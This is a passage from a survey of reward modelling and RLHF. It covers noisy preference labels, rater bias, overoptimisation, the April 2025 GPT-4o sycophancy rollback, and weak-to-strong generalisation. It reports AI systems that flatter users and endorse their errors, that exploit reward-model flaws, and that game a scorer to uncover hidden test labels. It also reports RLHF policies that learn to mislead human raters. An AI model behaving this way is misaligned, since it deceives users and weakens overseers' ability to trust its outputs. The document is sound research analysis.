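Even a perfect measure of accuracy would not show how well a reward model trains a policy. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses gets the higher reward, while policy updates also depend on the size of the difference. Razin and colleagues capture this with reward variance, which they define for a given prompt and policy as

reward variance = average of (reward − mean reward)²

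Both averages are taken over the responses the policy gives to the prompt. Suppose a policy gives four responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. The two models rank the responses identically, but the variances of their scores are 0.05 and 0.0005.

Basic policy-gradient training pushes the probability of each response up or down in proportion to how far its reward is from the mean, so the pushes from the second model are a tenth as large. Razin and colleagues prove that the pushes cannot grow quickly once training is under way, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the training objective small. Their lower bound on training time, which grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, is 4.6 times as high for the second model.

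Multiplying the second model's rewards by ten would remove the difference, so the researchers put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling can also make up for much of the shrinkage that flipped labels cause, but it does not help a reward model that clearly separates rare responses and gives nearly equal scores to those the policy usually produces.

The paper also proves two results for a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable parameter. First, for any starting policy, a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise the true reward much faster than some perfectly accurate ones, because it gives one good response a far higher reward than all the others. Second, which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy, since a model may give clearly different rewards to the usual responses of one policy but similar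 rewards to those of another.

To test the theory, the researchers trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, so the labels contained no rater error. They trained five reward models on pairs labeled by ArmoRM, varying the share that came from the policy itself rather than from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

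| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

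Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.40 for accuracy and 0.94 for the average of the two. The experiment covered only a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate with a low variance, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a test of accuracy, had the highest variance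 for every policy. Policies trained with it learned to earn high rewards from it, but their true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model differed between policies.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is therefore a poor measure of the quality of the feedback it was trained on. Noisy test labels can lower the score, and accuracy on other models' responses may not carry over to the policy's own, as in the table, where it drops from 76% to 59%. Accuracy is a better guide when a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several finished responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate model is always optimal for this use.

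### Correcting for a known flip rate

Much of the research on noisy preference labels uses direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. It adjusts the policy until the Bradley–Terry formula fits the labels. The loss on a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives it. Let L be the loss on the recorded label and L′ the loss if the label were reversed.

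Label smoothing hedges by mixing in some of the reversed label, with loss (1 − e)L + eL′. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed label instead:

robust loss = [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. For a true preference of 90%, a flip rate of 20% and plenty of labels, the methods lead to different results:

| Method | Preference learned | Reward gap |
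|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 64% | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | 90% | 2.20 |

Label smoothing therefore shrinks the gap further. It can still help when each pair has only one label, because plain DPO keeps widening the gap there without limit, while smoothing stops widening it at 1.39. Robust DPO pushes harder than plain DPO on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

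Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With 40% of labels flipped, the average reward was 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for plain DPO on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, smoothing did raise the average, from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94. The flips fitted the method's assumptions exactly because the researchers made them at random and at a known rate. With real labels, a developer has to find that rate by trial and error.

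### Finding the mislabelled pairs

Another approach is to give less weight to labels that look wrong. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that DPO handles poor responses in the data well but flipped labels badly, and adds a parameter that reduces the influence of implausible pairs. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that a flipped label keeps some influence, however implausible it is, under this method, plain DPO, label smoothing and robust DPO. They propose Hölder-DPO, in which that influence falls to zero as the label becomes less plausible. In their analysis, the method multiplies a flipped label's influence by p^γ, where p is the probability that the trained policy implies for the label and γ is a setting, usually 2. With γ = 2, a label with p = 0.1 keeps 1% of its influence.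 After training, the method estimates the share of flipped labels and flags that share of the pairs, choosing those with the lowest p.

On the film reviews, the estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20%. When 40% of the labels were flipped, the method estimated 24%, and 93% of the pairs it flagged were flipped, so it found about 55% of the flips. With γ = 6, it estimated 41% and found about 86% of the flips, but more of its flags were wrong. A developer with real labels would not know which setting gave the better estimate.

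Fujisawa and colleagues also applied the method to Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot comparisons and estimated that about 25% of its labels were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs improved the results of every training method they tried, as judged by GPT-4. Plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. But in many of the removed pairs, both responses helped with a harmful request that a model should refuse, so those labels may not have been accidental errors.

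The method assumes that a model of the clean data would give flipped labels almost no probability. This is reasonable when one response is clearly better, but if the true preference is 55%, a flipped label is almost as plausible as a correct one. Fujisawa and colleagues found that Hölder-DPO beat robust DPO on the film reviews, with an average reward of 0.94 at 40% flips, but Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had reported 0.99 for robust DPO on nearly the same task. Details of the training set-up evidently matter a great deal, and the two papers do not show which method is better.

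### Weighting raters by reliability

If several identified raters label each pair, developers can also use the pattern of their disagreements. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the Dawid–Skene method to estimate each rater's error rates and the most likely true label. They drop pairs whose most likely label is a tie and give the others more weight when reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a pair with a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, and one with a 3–2 vote gets 0.51.

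The method works partly by discarding contested pairs. It classed 29% of the pairs in the dataset MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on this dataset, the method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The win rate was 42.5% without the reliability estimates and 45.4% without the weights, so most of the gain came from the estimates. But for Qwen2.5-7B, the method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. On the dataset HelpSteer2, it raised Llama's win rate from 35.0% to 36.7%, but the model had scored 36.9% before any preference training. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as a separate rater.

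Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has a true preference behind its conflicting labels. That assumption is doubtful for these two datasets, because Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements in them to taste or unclear prompts.

Selecting pairs by agreement can also change what a reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor measured the rank correlation between reward models' scores and experts' ratings of summaries, where 1 means the same order. For the model trained on the pairs with the highest agreement, the correlation was 0.72 for factual consistency and 0.29 for coherence. For a model trained on pairs with a range of agreement, it was 0.22 for factual consistency and 0.53 for coherence.

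### Errors that depend on the pair

Methods designed for uniform flips can fail when some pairs are more error-prone than others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated robots. A program labelled pairs of movement clips by their true reward and then reversed 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or according to some feature of the pair. The researchers trained the robots with RIME, a method that filters or reverses labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. These are the final scores on one task, in which a two-legged robot learns to run:

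| Labels reversed | Score at 10% reversed | Score at 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 652 | 309 |
| Mostly pairs of similar clips | 585 | 270 |
| Pairs the reward model was least sure about | 550 | 2 |
| A mixture of the two criteria above | 562 | 0 |

The collapse in the last two rows fits the formula for flipped labels. Reversing every label in a group of pairs makes e equal to 1 for that group, so the preference reverses instead of weakening. RIME has trouble detecting these errors because the reward model makes no confident predictions about these pairs that the labels could contradict.

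Across three tasks, errors that depended on the pair did more harm than random ones in 83% of cases at a 10% error rate. Each result averages only five runs whose scores varied widely, so chance could explain many of the individual differences. On a walking task at a 40% error rate, however, reversing the labels of similar clips did less harm than random flips (a score of 360 compared with 120). Similar clips usually deserve similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. RIME, which filters out noisy labels, often did worse than methods with no filter. On the running task, it failed to come first in 94% of cases.

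Li and colleagues also used versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL as raters to compare images from a task in which a cart balances a pole. The smallest version was wrong on 46% of pairs, mostly those with similar images. The policy trained on its labels scored −201, where scores closer to zero are better, while a policy trained on labels with random errors at the same rate scored −2,237. A larger version was wrong on only 7% of pairs, but the policy trained on its labels scored −158, compared with −22 for random errors at that rate. The result for the larger version comes from a single run.

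## What happens when raters share a bias?

If all raters favor a feature such as length, confidence, agreement with the user or a particular dialect, neither more labels nor majority votes will remove the bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one agrees with the user and raters value agreement at 0.5 points of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose the agreeing response 62% of the time, and collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of that rate. A majority vote of five raters chooses it 72% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.95. Voting also widens the gaps that come from real differences in quality by a similar factor, so the bias stays about as large relative to quality.

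When raters share a bias, training magnifies it. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting policy agrees with it 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.5 points above every correction. The optimal policy's odds of agreeing are e^(0.5/τ) times the starting policy's, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty.

| Policy | Share of responses that agree with the false belief |
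|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% |
| Ideal policy, τ = 1 | 29% |
| Ideal policy, τ = 0.25 | 65% |
| Ideal policy, τ = 0.1 | 97% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting policy's responses, the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(r/τ), where r is the reward. At low τ, this correlation depends mostly on the few responses with the highest rewards. For example, suppose all corrections score 0, 99% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 1% score 3. Agreement scores worse on average, and at τ = 1 training reduces it from 20% of responses to 17%. But at τ = 0.5 it rises to 52%, because the policy concentrates on the rare agreeing responses that the reward model overrates most. Training can't amplify agreement with false beliefs if the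 starting policy never produces it.

### Length and formatting

The clearest evidence of length bias comes from reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests them on mathematics questions, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, scored the verbose correct answers higher than the concise ones, while some newer reward models overcorrected and scored them lower. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text, exclamation marks and paragraph breaks among other features that can sway reward models.

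Bias towards length is harder to show in human labels. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers because the detail is useful, and that some users ask for it. A correlation between length and preference therefore does not prove bias. To test for bias, researchers would have to vary length while holding the content fixed.

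Policies also become wordier after training with either RLHF or DPO, according to earlier studies cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026).

### Persuasive errors

Raters who cannot check an answer may judge it by how convincing it sounds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they compared a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception with a response that corrected it. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time.

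Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each falsehood with the explained correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, so both human labels and a reward model showed the weakness. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by using the falsehood that another Anthropic reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone, because the responses differed in content as well as style.

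In the same experiment, a model prompted to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception, and the Claude 2 reward model picked one. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have done so about 25% of the time, because some sets of responses contained no truthful one.

### Agreement with the user

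Sycophancy usually means telling users what they want to hear, especially by endorsing their mistaken beliefs. To find its origin, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 of Anthropic's human preference labels. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used these comparisons to predict which response the rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But the effects were modest, with no single feature changing the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

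This analysis did not distinguish between agreeing with users who are right and agreeing with users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction for three public datasets, using an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the preferred response agreed more with the user's claim, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

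| User's claim | HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, much of the preference for agreement seems justified, since it is strong for valid factual claims and weak for invalid moral ones. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, members of the public judge replies to their own questions, and they favoured agreement most when their moral claims were invalid. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people rating responses to their own prompts would reward agreement more, partly because they share the misconception in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, because the datasets also differ in their topics,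 instructions and models. The comparison also doesn't account for other qualities of the responses, so a more agreeable response may have won for another reason. Even a justified preference for agreement could cause trouble if a reward model learns from it to reward agreement in general.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for the bias. For each prompt in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. On those prompts, the reward models would train a policy to endorse the user's error.

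The researchers then selected the highest-reward response out of N, for increasing values of N. Selection made sycophancy more common where the reward model had favoured agreement and rarer where it had favoured correction. This may help explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues found for trained policies. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to select among responses from an earlier model, sycophancy fell on two of their three measures.

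Sycophancy can also come from sources other than raters. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to earlier stages of training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

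### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true reward, so that they could measure how far a policy's reward departed from its true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a decline called overoptimisation.

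They optimised the policies either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold reward fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. Halving β would double the peak gain. The best-of-n curve, fitted on values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

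The experiments also show what delays the decline:

- Larger proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, reached higher gold scores, with β changing smoothly as size increased.
- More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same labels brought no gain, while four times as many labels brought a substantial one.
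- A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.
- A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The labels in this experiment followed the gold model exactly, so the decline in gold score came from the proxies' errors, not from rater bias. Simple random noise in the proxy's scores would not explain the decline either. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy reward would still raise the gold score by half a point on average. If human raters shared a bias, the gold curve would measure only their approval, and true quality could start to fall while approval was still rising.

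*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Overoptimization can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

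√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Drift beyond roughly log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Labels also have steeply diminishing returns: by this formula, going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only 17%. The law held when the researchers added random noise to the labels. They did not test a shared bias.

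### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the updated model was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

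The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The policy plausibly learned a bias that users shared, but OpenAI calls its explanation of the update an early assessment and gives no results from training without the new reward. The changes to the model's memory and data may also have contributed.

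OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but this trial was not an independent check on the new reward, because both relied on users' approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

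The company first changed the model's system prompt and then restored the previous version of the model. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### When users approve of what may not help them

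Experiments suggest that users' approval can conflict with their interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating others. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic answers made people less inclined to act prosocially. Yet participants rated these answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings would reward the sycophantic answers.

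A behaviour that may do harm can also have no effect on ratings. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post in three ways: without special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. AI judges scored how much each response comforted the user, offered another perspective and endorsed the user's view of events. Both roles offered more comfort than the default. The friend endorsed the user's view more and offered other perspectives less, while the therapist did the reverse.

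The researchers showed a sample of the responses to 94 American adults, who rated the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was well within the margin the researchers had set in advance for equivalence. A reward model trained on these ratings would score the two styles almost equally, so it would not stop a policy from drifting towards endorsement if another reward favoured it.

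The study doesn't show that the therapist's answers helped people more, because participants judged replies to strangers and nobody measured how the original posters fared. Endorsement can also be appropriate, such as when someone really has been treated unfairly. Even the two clinically trained raters agreed only moderately about which replies contained endorsement, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 and a wide margin of error.

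### Removing a known bias

The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract a penalty for each word or token. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without such a penalty, using four runs for each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
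| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended TriviaQA questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty worked. The researchers call it reward bias substitution when removing one source of undeserved reward leads the policy to exploit another. For example, dropping a hedge shortens an answer and makes it sound more confident. Models trained without the penalty stayed as accurate as the starting model, so the penalty evidently caused the drop in accuracy. But some of that drop may have come directly from giving the model less room to answer, rather than from a shift towards confidence.

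A correction can also appear to work across a whole dataset but fail among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts in one dataset. After the correction, four leading reward models favoured shorter answers among responses to the same prompt, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. Training rewards a policy for producing the higher-scoring responses to each prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more than the one across the dataset.

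The researchers also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true rewards. Which of these happens depends on the responses the starting policy tends to produce. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward and measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting responses. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. The 2024 study of DPO found that a length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

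Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy. In the example at the start of this section, where every agreeing response scored 0.5 points too high, the penalty is 0.5 and agreement stays at 20%. They cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling, but they did not train a model with their own penalty. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement with false claims, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

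Better instructions for raters might reduce the bias at its source, but the evidence is thin. Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, shows almost no overall preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its procedure may have led raters to judge more carefully, though no experiment has separated the effect of the procedure from that of the choice of raters and prompts. Chi and colleagues asked about three people per response whether it endorsed the user's view. The majority vote still missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that two trained raters had both identified. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 25% to 58%.

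## Can a trained model become better than its raters?

A policy can become better than its raters at producing answers if they usually recognise the better of two answers, because raters can reward a good response without being able to write one. Raters who share a bias still pass it on to the policy, and researchers disagree about whether a policy can also surpass its raters on tasks they misjudge.

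### The case for a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that relying on human judgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what a model can learn. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice or a proposed experiment usually does so before anyone has acted on it, which they call prejudgement. The reward then reflects what the expert expects to happen, so "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater".

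Suppose an assistant can recommend either of two exercise plans. Plan B lowers users' resting heart rate more, but experts prefer plan A in 70% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, plan A's reward is 0.85 higher than plan B's, so training moves the policy towards plan A. If the reward were the measured drop in heart rate, training would favour plan B instead.

Silver and Sutton call such measurements grounded rewards. Their examples include exam results for a language tutor and the tensile strength of a new material. People can supply grounded rewards too. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it. Silver and Sutton suggest letting a user's goals and feedback determine which signals the reward uses, so that the model stays useful for many purposes.

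A grounded reward can still be a poor target. Silver and Sutton list likes and profit among possible signals, but a user may like advice that turns out badly. Other consequences, such as the effects of career advice, may take years to appear.

### Judging, pooling and searching

Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, which can let a policy become more accurate than its judge. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a judge whose errors are random accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A developer trains the policy to imitate the accepted answers and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine (0.9 / 0.1), so the share of right answers rises from 1% to 8%, 45%, 88% and 98.5%. After four rounds, the policy is right more often than its judge.

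The calculation depends on the judge's mistakes being random. If one in 1,000 original answers is wrong in a way that the judge always accepts, such answers make up 13% of the total after four rounds and outnumber the right answers after 22. Judging an answer also loses its advantage over producing one when it takes as much work, as with a claim about a long story that the rater has not read.

Pooled judgements can be more accurate than a single rater's, but only if the raters' errors are sufficiently independent. Silver and Sutton give an example in which they are not. A model trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. Polling more experts from the same period would not have corrected their shared assumptions, because that required experiments.

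Search can find responses that no rater could have written. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. They also cite AlphaZero, which discovered new strategies in chess and Go. Both systems got reliable feedback, AlphaProof from the proof checker and AlphaZero from the rules of the game.

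If the judge is flawed, search can find its flaws instead of better solutions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better training methods. The agents could submit predictions to a program that scored them against hidden test labels. They learned to uncover a label by trying both possible answers to a question and seeing which raised the score. None of the researchers had predicted this. They found that they could understand and verify the agents' methods much faster than they could have invented them, but they expect methods to be harder to check if developers reward only results.

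### Training strong models on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a model can outperform its supervisor by using small language models in place of human raters. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, and treated its performance as the ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

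PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the size of the gain varied greatly.

| Task | PGR with plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
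| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting the preferences of ChatGPT's raters | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

A student can beat its supervisor because it already knows much about the task from earlier training, and the weak labels only need to draw this knowledge out. In early experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Random errors are the hardest to imitate because they have no pattern to learn. The researchers also added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

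Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling went so much worse, but their experiments suggest two partial explanations. One is that students learned the supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR, but finding the peak requires the correct labels. The other is that the student may have lacked a ready internal representation of what raters prefer. Training it first to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels, added about 10–20 points. Together, the two changes brought the PGR to 30–40%.

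For reward modelling, the labels treated as correct were human preferences, so even a PGR of 100% would only show that a model had matched one trained directly on human labels, not that it had surpassed people. The researchers also measured only the accuracy of the reward models and did not train policies with them.

The comparison with human raters may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, which would make human errors easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors. The student models had also been trained on human-written text about many of the tasks before the experiment, whereas a superhuman model's training data might contain no examples of superhuman work.

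*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, reaches similar conclusions about what limits the student. Its bounds depend on how well the supervisor generalises and how closely the supervisor's confidence matches its accuracy. Based on these bounds, the paper warns against training too long on weak labels. Experiments on interactive tasks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance.

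A student model's advantage over its supervisor on one dataset may not carry over to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used reward models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to supervise ones with 8 billion, then tested the students on datasets from other sources. A student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the same dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. The researchers then trained students with a penalty for changes to their internal representations during training. This gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on a new dataset.

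PGR can be misleading. One student model in Le and colleagues' study had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset but transferred poorly to another. PGR divides by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so when that gap is tiny, even a small gain over the supervisor produces a very large PGR. For example, if the supervisor scores 80.0%, the ceiling is 80.1% and the student scores 81.5%, the PGR is 1,500%.

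AI agents run by Wen, Qiu and colleagues achieved the largest gain reported for chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 97% within five days at a cost of about $18,000. This figure is hard to interpret because the agents had unlimited access to test scores, although their best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data. When the researchers applied another of the agents' top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

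### Policies that mislead their raters

Weak labellers in these experiments make mistakes, but the student does not try to cause them. In RLHF, the policy earns reward by producing responses that its judge accepts, so training can make the judge's task harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with human raters on two tasks:

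- **Questions about stories.** The policy chose one of two answers and argued for it. Raters had three minutes to judge the answer, with access to a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers recruited 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, including teachers, writers and editors.
- **Programming.** The policy wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

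For the story questions, the researchers trained one policy with a general reward model based on public chatbot comparisons and another with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how raters check code. For 250 questions per dataset, the researchers then had people judge responses written before and after training, without telling them which policy wrote each response.

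| Measure | Stories, general reward model | Stories, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in raters' approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
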